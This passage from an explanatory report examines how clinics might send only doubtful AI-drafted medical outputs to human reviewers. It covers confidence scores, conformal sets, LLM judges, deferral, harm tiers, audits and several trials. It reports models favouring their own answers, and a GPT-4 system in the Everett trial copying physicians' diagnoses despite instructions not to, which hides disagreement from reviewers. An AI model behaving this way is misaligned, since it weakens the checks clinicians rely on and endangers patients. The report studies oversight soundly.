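| EF | 49% | 40% | about 35% | about 65% |
| Logits (the model's raw scores) | 63% | 59% | about 25% | about 75% |

A random 20% of answers would include about 20% of the errors, so the raw scores were only slightly better than chance. The best method put half the errors in a fifth of the answers, but that would not be enough for the clinic. If reviewers detected 60% of the errors in the flagged drafts, they would catch 30% of all errors, compared with 35% under full review. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,000 flagged drafts would cost the same $50,000. The comparison is rough because AlpaCare-7B made errors far more often than the clinic's model.

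EF's curve was also irregular. Over the most confident half of its answers, risk rose and fell between 14% and 49%, so a clinic that required higher confidence could have released worse answers.

### Repeated answers and conformal guarantees

A clinic can also give the model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. This works even when the vendor doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. Comparing the answers is simple for multiple-choice questions, but with free text the software has to judge whether two differently worded drafts mean the same thing.

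A consistent model can still be wrong. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five models grade the same set of medical answers three times. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed with their own earlier grades at 0.90 on average, but with clinicians at only 0.22. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.32.

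Another version has one model play several specialists. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI CONSILIUM* on 190 difficult published cases, using eight models and two report formats. The simulated specialists voted on a shared report, and all of them accepted the first version in 39.6% of the 3,040 runs. A clinic that flagged every report whose first version drew a dissenting vote would therefore send about 60% of reports to a human reviewer. It would send about a fifth with GPT-5.6-Sol and all of them with Qwen3.5-27B, so changing the model could multiply the reviewers' work.

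The specialists then discussed and revised the report for up to five rounds, and 97.8% of runs ended in unanimous agreement. Extra rounds were not associated with better final reports. A clinic that wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record the votes before any discussion.

Conformal prediction turns scores of this kind into a statistical guarantee. For a multiple-choice test, one version works as follows:

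1. The developer collects n questions with known answers and has the model answer each one many times.
2. Each question gets a score, the share of repeats that did not choose the right answer.
3. For a 90% target, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 questions, this is the 90th.
4. For a new question, the software keeps every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.6, an option stays if at least 40% of the repeats chose it.

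A question with one remaining option can skip review, and a question with several or none goes to a person. With this method, the remaining options will include the right answer for at least 90% of new questions on average, provided that the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable roughly means that the questions come from the same population and their order doesn't matter. The 90% is also called coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of outputs released without review.

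*Mind the Gap* (2025) built such sets from repeated answers to clinical questions, with a 90% target. The cut-offs for three models ranged from 0.65 to 0.80, so a clinic that switches models has to calibrate again. The paper also reports results by specialty, which is sensible because an average of 90% could mean 95% in four specialties and 70% in a fifth.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for selective review, because it doesn't cover the released answers separately. Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions end up with a single option and those answers are released. The 90% target allows 100 sets to lack the right answer, and all 100 could be among those 700. Then about 14% of the released answers would be wrong, even though the target was met. A drafted reply or a visit note also has no list of options, so a developer would first have to break it into claims that software can score.

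### Disagreement among different models

Answers from different developers' models should share fewer mistakes than repeated answers from one model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether answers to medical questions expressed appropriate uncertainty, and clinicians rated 50 of the same answers. When two approvals out of four were enough, the models passed 16 answers that the stricter clinician would have failed, compared with 8 or 9 such answers when all four had to approve.

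If a clinic had sent every split vote to a person, it would have flagged about half of the bad answers that the looser rule let through. All four models approved the rest. Grok alone did about as well as the unanimous panel, so the additional models may have added little beyond cost. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only 50 answers, with one strict clinician as the standard.

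Disagreement can also flag outputs that contain no error. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* notes that many clinical decisions have no single correct answer. Two models may differ on a question that good doctors would also disagree about. A person should probably make that decision anyway, but reviewing it leaves less time to look for errors. The clinic should not count such cases as errors caught.

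### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Its main attraction is its low price. In Williams's study, a human evaluation cost $9.17 per response, about 75 times as much as the most expensive judge, which cost about 12 cents. At that price, judging all 10,000 drafts would cost the clinic $1,200 and raise the cost per error caught from $298 to about $312.

Whether judges grade as physicians do is disputed. Bokov and colleagues cite three studies that give quite different impressions:

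- Croxford and colleagues (2025) had models grade summaries of patient records on nine attributes. According to *Artificial Authority*, the best judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, and physicians took about ten minutes.
- Shi and colleagues (2026) compared more than 400 physicians with matched AI evaluators on real cases from several centres. Bokov and colleagues report that the ratings differed substantially.
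- Williams and colleagues compared five judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four of eleven criteria.

Part of the difference comes from the task, because judging a summary against a record is narrower than judging advice about a patient. Judging the advice in Williams's study also required information about how health care works in Rwanda, which the judges' short prompts did not include.

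The method of comparison probably matters as much. Croxford's figure is a single coefficient for overall agreement, while Williams and colleagues tested each criterion separately and required the judge's expected score to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians' on a five-point scale. A judge can agree well with clinicians overall but poorly on a particular criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of judges that graded responses to people with psychosis reached an overall kappa of 0.74 with clinicians, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

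Safety seems to be one of the harder criteria. On a scale from 0 to 3, Bokov's own judge differed from physicians in validation by an average of 0.50 points on the management plan and 1.07 on safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models came within one point of clinicians 79% of the time on safety, the lowest rate of six dimensions.

Because experts often disagree, the same LLM judge can also look good or bad depending on the standard a study uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

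Some LLM judges match people on a well-defined task. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second group of experts did, although the second group rescored only 30 cases. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians agreed on 93.1% of answers to real patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852.

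A model that judges one clinical task well doesn't reliably judge others well. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested models as judges on five clinical tasks, and no unmodified model matched the agreement between physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them 28% to 30% of the time. A clinic would have to test a judge on the clinic's own drafts before relying on it.

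For selective review, the invented clinic needs to know how often the judge flags wrong drafts and how often it flags correct ones. Percentage agreement is the wrong measure, because a judge that approved every draft would be right about 98% of them and catch no errors. For 1,000 flagged drafts to include 140 of the 200 errors, the judge can wrongly flag only 860 of the 9,800 correct drafts, or 8.8%. If it wrongly flagged 20%, reviewers would have 2,100 drafts to read, and the cost would rise to $52,500, more than the clinic paid to review everything.

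A harsh or lenient judge is less of a problem, because the clinic can move the cut-off. In Williams's study, GPT-5 was consistently harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient. But moving the cut-off doesn't help when the judge misses a problem entirely. The judges gave almost all of about 3,000 responses a perfect score on demographic bias, while clinicians saw bias in some. Combining the judges did not solve this, and the best combination matched clinicians on only one more criterion than Claude alone.

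The model that wrote a draft is also a poor choice to judge it. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did.

### Learned deferral

With learned deferral, developers train a system to decide whether the model or a person should handle each case. They train it on cases answered by both, and it learns to hand over a case when the person is likely enough to do better. This criterion is sound in principle, because review adds little when both the model and a hurried clinician would get a case wrong. But the training data must include what real reviewers do with real drafts. If developers assume that a person always corrects the error, the system will hand over many cases that reviewers won't improve.

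*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that also uses disagreement, here among versions of its prompt, to decide when to defer. The system improves its own prompt over several rounds, keeps the earlier versions and combines the prescriptions they lead to. It makes a recommendation when these concentrate on one choice and defers when they are spread out.

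A system can also learn how to weigh several signals. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) trained a detector on measures of a model's uncertainty and on features of the question and the retrieved documents. It set the cut-off on training questions and kept it for new ones, so the share of questions answered could differ from the target. A clinic with enough reviewers for 1,000 flagged drafts could therefore receive 1,300.

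Some systems defer by waiting for more information instead of handing the case to a person. The system in *DoC* (2026) follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient and decides at each point whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait to hear more. *DoC* also describes MediQ, a system that can ask the patient another question before it answers. Both could prevent errors, but neither gives the share of wrong drafts that a clinic would catch by sending cases to a reviewer.

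### Rules by potential harm

A clinic can sort outputs by the possible consequences of an error rather than by the model's uncertainty. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) propose this for Australian intensive care in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*. They assign each use to a tier according to the harm an error could cause, whether the resulting decision can be reversed, and how much judgement a clinician needs to use the output safely.

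| Tier | Examples | Proposed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Discharge summaries, handover notes, teaching material | A clinician reviews the output before use |
| 2, moderate risk | Summaries for ward rounds, interpretation of guidelines, checklists | A clinician verifies it and treats it as advice, under institutional guidance |
| 3, high risk | Drug doses, ventilator settings, triage, end-of-life decisions | No routine use, only governed research or pilots |

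The framework varies the amount of oversight but requires some review of every draft, even in the lowest tier. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) also want oversight in proportion to potential harm, but they say in *Balancing Innovation and Control* that requiring it for every output is not always practical or necessary.

Six authors set the intensive-care framework's tiers by consensus, and they describe the tiers as a basis for research that has not yet been tested prospectively. Some placements are open to question. Tier 1 assumes that errors are easy to notice and reverse, but physicians missed most of the errors in the simulated inbox. A discharge summary that omits a change of medication may harm the patient after they have gone home.

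A major advantage of selecting cases by potential harm is that it doesn't depend on the model or a judge detecting a problem. If every medication change goes to a pharmacist, that includes wrong doses the model gave with confidence. The rule also keeps working after a vendor updates the model.

Its weakness is that it does not select drafts by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of the clinic's drafts concern medication and contain 20 of the 200 errors, only their proportional share. Ten-minute reviews of these drafts, at a 60% detection rate, would catch 12 errors, compared with 70 from full review. But if each medication error does $50,000 of harm and each of the others $500, those 12 catches prevent $600,000 of harm. Full review, at a 35% detection rate, would catch 7 medication errors and 63 others, and prevent $381,500. When harm is this uneven, s in the condition should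 be the flagged drafts' share of total harm, here about 92%, instead of their share of errors.

The clinic could combine the methods by sending all medication drafts to a person and using a judge or a confidence score for the rest.

### Errors that escape selection

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, at least one model was right on 96.3% of a journal's picture quizzes, so all of them were wrong on the other 3.7%. Flagging every case on which the models disagreed would therefore miss wrong answers in at most 3.7% of cases, and in fewer if the models gave different wrong answers. That is a good result for a quiz, but in the invented clinic only 2% of drafts are seriously wrong. If the models shared serious errors at even half the quiz rate, or 1.85% of drafts, flagging disagreements would miss most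 of the seriously wrong drafts.

Models can also share a blind spot while agreeing with clinicians on almost everything else. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three models and two clinicians classified 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. The models' majority vote agreed almost perfectly with each clinician on the main question, whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. But the clinicians classified 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, while the majority vote classified none that way. If the clinic had validated this panel only on the main question, it would not have detected this difference.

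These methods are also likely to miss confident errors, for a similar reason. A model that learned outdated guidance from thousands of documents, such as the vaccination advice in the simulated inbox, may give it with high confidence, repeat it every time, and agree with other models trained on the same documents. A judge would catch the error only with access to the current guidance.

Omissions are also hard to catch. If a scribe leaves the patient's weight loss out of every version of a note, the versions agree, and a judge that sees only the note can't detect the omission. The clinic would have to give the judge the transcript, and even then the evidence that judges catch omissions is mixed. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge and a senior ophthalmologist agreed well on whether answers were accurate (kappa 0.788) but less well on whether they were complete (0.436).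 The study's two doctors also agreed less on completeness. Williams's judges, however, penalized irrelevant content less than missing information.

A signal can also stop working when the patients change. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer* notes that accurate models can have poorly calibrated confidence, especially on data unlike their training data. When Williams and colleagues moved from English to Kinyarwanda, GPT-5 became harsher and MedGemma more lenient, so the same cut-off would flag a different share of drafts in each language. A conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Test results may not describe even the original patients well. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe that developers and researchers still evaluate clinical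 AI tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions.

Suppose a change in the clinic's patients reduces the share of all errors that fall in flagged drafts from 70% to 50%. Reviewers would then catch 60 errors, fewer than the 70 they would catch under full review. They would still read 1,000 drafts, and finding fewer errors could easily look like an improvement in the model.

### Why a small audit can't measure what was missed

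The usual protection is to have a person check a random sample of the unflagged drafts. In the example, 9,000 drafts go out unread, and 60 of them are seriously wrong. A 2% sample contains 180 drafts, of which 1.2 on average are seriously wrong. At ten minutes a draft, the audit costs $4,500, and an auditor with the 60% detection rate would find an average of 0.7 errors.

Even an auditor who missed nothing would have a 30% chance of finding no errors. If the sample of 180 were clean, the clinic could conclude only that the error rate among unflagged drafts is probably below about 1.7%, so there could still be as many as 150 errors in the 9,000. If the auditor found one error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 error to about 275. The clinic couldn't tell whether its selection was working as planned or had failed completely.

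To find about 15 errors, enough for a rough estimate, the clinic would need to audit 2,250 drafts. At $25 each this would cost about $56,000, more than reviewing all 10,000 drafts quickly. The clinic could instead combine the small audits from twelve batches, which would give 2,160 audited drafts and about 14 errors at no extra cost. But if the signal failed in the tenth batch, the nine good batches before it would hide much of the damage.

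The small audit is more useful for detecting large failures. If a vendor's update raised the error rate among unflagged drafts to 5%, a sample of 180 would contain about nine errors. If the auditor missed nothing, an alarm triggered by four or more errors would detect this increase about 98% of the time and go off in about 3% of normal batches.

To estimate s directly, the clinic could plant errors in copies of old drafts and run only the selection software on them. Reviewers and patients would never see the copies, so Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures wouldn't apply. If the software flagged 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for s would be roughly 60% to 78%, which is far more precise than any estimate from 180 drafts. The estimate would hold only for errors like the planted ones, which are unlikely to include kinds of error that nobody at the clinic has thought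 of.

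## Trials and deployments that direct or reduce human review

A warning that correctly picks out doubtful outputs helps only if clinicians act on it, so researchers have to test it with people. Most of the trials so far changed what reviewers looked at, or when, but still had a person review every case. Sweden's breast screening trial cut the number of human readings. A pilot in Utah is designed to end routine review of some prescriptions.

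### A colour warning beside the advice

An earlier trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues showed that planted errors misled trained physicians. In 2026 the group tested a remedy. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could consult or ignore. The advice for three vignettes contained planted errors. One group of physicians saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour.

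Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the advice, and these ratings set the colour of the light. According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, the light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered a similar score by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The score depends heavily on the final diagnosis, which earns up to 18 points, compared with three for naming three plausible diagnoses, according to a copy of the registration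 at Syfrah (2026).

The abstract reports only this overall difference, which doesn't show how physicians responded when the colour was wrong. They might have trusted an error more because it was marked green, or abandoned good advice because it was marked red. The strict rule for green should make false reassurance rare, but it should also put more warnings on correct advice. Even a separate analysis of the wrong colours would reveal little, because all the physicians saw the same six pieces of advice, of which perhaps one or two had the wrong colour.

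False warnings would be a bigger problem in a clinic than in the trial, because errors would be rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. In the trial, where half the advice was wrong, 90% of red lights would be justified. In the invented clinic, with 200 serious errors in 10,000 drafts, 180 red lights would be justified and 980 would be false. Clinicians who found that about five out of six warnings were false might well stop reading them.

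The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect. GPT-5.1 helped rate advice that ChatGPT-5.1 had generated, and a model is more likely to detect an error that researchers inserted than one it would make itself.

Physicians saw either both the colour and the general accuracy figure or neither, so the trial can't separate the two effects. General warnings barely helped medical students in the trial described earlier, so the colour is the more likely cause. To confirm this, researchers would need a group that saw randomly assigned colours.

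### Asking the doctor or the model first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the model gives an opinion first. They recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system, read its analysis and then revised or kept their answers. The system could also produce a table that compared the two opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

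Physicians averaged 75% before they saw any AI output. Those who then consulted the model averaged 82%, and those who saw its analysis from the start averaged 85%. The model alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

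The trial can't show whether physicians are better at rejecting a wrong answer from the model when they answer first or when they see the model's answer first. The researchers planted no errors, and the model did better than physicians working without it, so anyone who simply followed it would usually have gained. Although the result appears to contradict the advice that reviewers should form their own view first, the dermatology study described earlier still gives some reason to do so.

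Among physicians who answered first, after they consulted the model, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Some of the gain may have come from simply reconsidering the case. Physicians may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they could revise them, which would make the 75% too low.

When physicians answered first, the model tended to copy them. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three diagnoses with the model's supposedly independent list in 58 cases. The model's list included all three in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not, despite instructions to disregard those answers. Doctors can learn almost nothing from such agreement, and a rule that sends disagreements to a second reviewer would miss the contested cases it hides. A clinic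 can avoid the problem by having the software generate its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At $150 an hour, 92 seconds cost about $3.80, a large increase for a two-minute review but a small one for a twenty-minute review.

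### Reviewing after an AI interview

Google's AMIE is a conversational system that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that interviews the patient by text but leaves any personal medical advice to a physician. After the interview, it drafts a structured note and a message to the patient that gives a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

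Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. The supervising physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know who had conducted each interview.

Supervising AMIE took physicians around 40% less time than a full text consultation, but this estimate is uncertain because the consultation time comes from an earlier study. Within this trial, reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

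Independent physicians rated the overall result, including the supervisor's edits and decision, favourably in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the early-career physicians and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had no training in interviewing by text under these restrictions.

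The supervisors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, but the independent physicians considered the supervisor's decision appropriate in only half. Their most common objection was that the supervisor had not edited the notes appropriately. The edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13, so if those ratings are right, review made AMIE's diagnoses worse overall.

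The ratings may be unfair to the supervisors. Supervisors often shortened long notes by removing the reasons for the diagnosis, which a grader might mark down even though a busy colleague might welcome it. They also often added urgent tests or a referral to a higher level of care, which changed the plan rather than the diagnosis. Still, some edits apparently replaced good content with worse, which is another reason not to count edits as errors caught.

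Supervisors seem to have handled hallucinations better. AMIE's notes contained invented details about as often as the clinicians' notes contained misremembered ones, and Vedadi and colleagues report from a qualitative analysis that supervisors consistently corrected the hallucinations. Having the transcript beside the note probably helped, but supervisors still had to notice when a relevant question had not been asked, and they could get it asked only by requesting another consultation. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning-sign questions listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians, though a good clinician would not be expected to ask all of them.

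### Penda Health's AI Consult

In Kenya, Penda Health uses a language model tool, AI Consult, to check clinicians' work. The tool reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and gives feedback automatically. Green means it found no problem, yellow a minor concern and red a critical one. Korom and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda tried an earlier version and concluded that the tool needed to step in at important moments without causing alert fatigue.

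The study by Penda and OpenAI covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These percentages are relative to the error rates of clinicians without the tool, not shares of all visits.

The Kenyan trial published in June 2026 tested the same product, now AI Consult 2.0 running on GPT-4o, in the same network of clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in the earlier study as almost identical, so the two sets of results are evidence about essentially one system. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool.

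The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinician and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

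The raw and adjusted results are in opposite directions partly because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

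*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) bases the claim in its title on an expert review of 2,000 records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and treatment plans and the completeness of notes improved by similar amounts. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be better writing about the same care. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

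Experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases in which the clinician followed the advice fully, the clinician did not fully follow it in the other 521.

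An accurate warning can fail to protect a patient because the clinician sees it but does not act on it, which is the reverse of automation bias. The clinician may be reluctant to change a treatment already chosen, or may lack the time, test or drug that the advice requires. Selective review has the same weakness if the reviewer of a flagged draft dismisses the flag.

The tool cost about four US cents per patient and barely affected the length of consultations, which had a median of 11 minutes in both groups. It added an automatic check but didn't replace any human review, since clinicians still saw every patient and made every decision.

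### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence that people can safely check less comes from the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI was image-analysis software, not a language model, and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

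| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI support, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The last row of the table is the best available measure of the cancers that screening missed, although some of the cancers it counts will have grown too fast to be visible at screening. That rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was clearly worse, and it was not.

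The 44% saving was in readings, and the saving in hours could be smaller if the remaining readings took longer. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the women. The software in the trial both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, and the marks may explain much of the increase in cancers found. If so, a clinic that only sorted its cases would not get the same benefit.

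MASAI also kept at least one human reader for every mammogram. It removed the second reader where the risk looked low. Most drafted messages and notes have only one reader, so removing that person is a much larger step. The trial is stronger evidence for using software to decide which outputs need two reviewers than for releasing outputs that nobody has read.

Text is also harder to score than a mammogram reading. Mammograms are read mainly to find out whether a woman has cancer, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show whether the reading was right. Developers can use those results to train the software, and researchers can use them to count the cancers it missed. A visit note may contain dozens of statements and leave out others that belong there, and no later test reveals most of the mistakes. If a note omits weight loss and another doctor diagnoses cancer a year later, people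 may never connect the diagnosis to the omission.

Researchers could still use MASAI's design for a narrow kind of text with a measurable outcome. For example, they might randomly assign drafted changes to anticoagulant doses to full or selective review and count bleeds and strokes. The trial would have to be large. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 primary care patients.

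### Ending routine review

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The system asks the patient questions to decide whether a renewal is safe. The pilot excludes drugs such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for ADHD. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a physician approving each one, though it is meant to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

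This task is narrower than recommending a treatment, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. The danger is that the patient's health may have changed since then, for example through pregnancy or kidney disease, and the patient may not think to mention it. A physician who sees only the patient's answers could miss the change as easily as the system could.

The number of reviews matters less than how carefully physicians do them. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals and they catch every error, the true error rate is probably below 1.2%. If they catch only 35% of errors, as in the invented clinic, the rate could be as high as 3.4%, or 340 wrong renewals in every 10,000. A better rule would be to plant a few fictitious unsafe renewal requests among the 250 and end routine review only if physicians caught most of them.

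Clinicians can also set limits in advance instead of approving each case. UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in 2025, gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits set by a clinician, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta. The system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Preset limits suit insulin because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, and a clinician can express the limits as numbers. Such limits would be much harder to write for a reply about a child's stomach pain.

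### The effect on reviewers

Selective review could leave clinicians with only difficult cases, but this did not happen in any of the four language model trials or in the mammography trial.

| Study | What happened to human review | What researchers asked or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, colour warning | Redirected towards doubtful advice, every case still with a physician | Diagnostic scores |
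| Everett and colleagues, order of opinions | Reordered, every case still with a physician | Enjoyment, confidence and willingness to use the tool |
| Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE | Moved to after the interview, every case still with a physician | Experience of each review, and mental workload in seven reviewers |
| Agweyu and colleagues, AI Consult | Clinician kept every decision, automatic check added | Patient outcomes, quality of records and patient satisfaction |
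| MASAI | Second reading removed for most women | Number of readings, not strain |

The AMIE study came closest to measuring strain. Supervisors rated their experience as fair or better in 80% of AMIE's cases, 75% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 65% of the early-career physicians' cases. Seven supervisors also completed a modified NASA-TLX and an interview. They preferred supervising AMIE, but reviewing and editing the notes took them considerable effort. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that AMIE's long notes increased the mental load. A shorter note might therefore help reviewers more than a more accurate one, as long as it keeps the facts they need.

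These supervisors saw a mixture of easy and hard scenarios, and MASAI's radiologists still read many low-risk mammograms between those that needed two readers. In Utah, by contrast, physicians who take the cases that the system refers would see few simple renewals once routine review ends. If reviewers in the invented clinic read only its 1,000 flagged drafts, they would spend half as many hours on review but lose the easy drafts that now give them some relief. Each hour could be more tiring than an hour of ordinary review, or more satisfying because reviewers would find errors more often.
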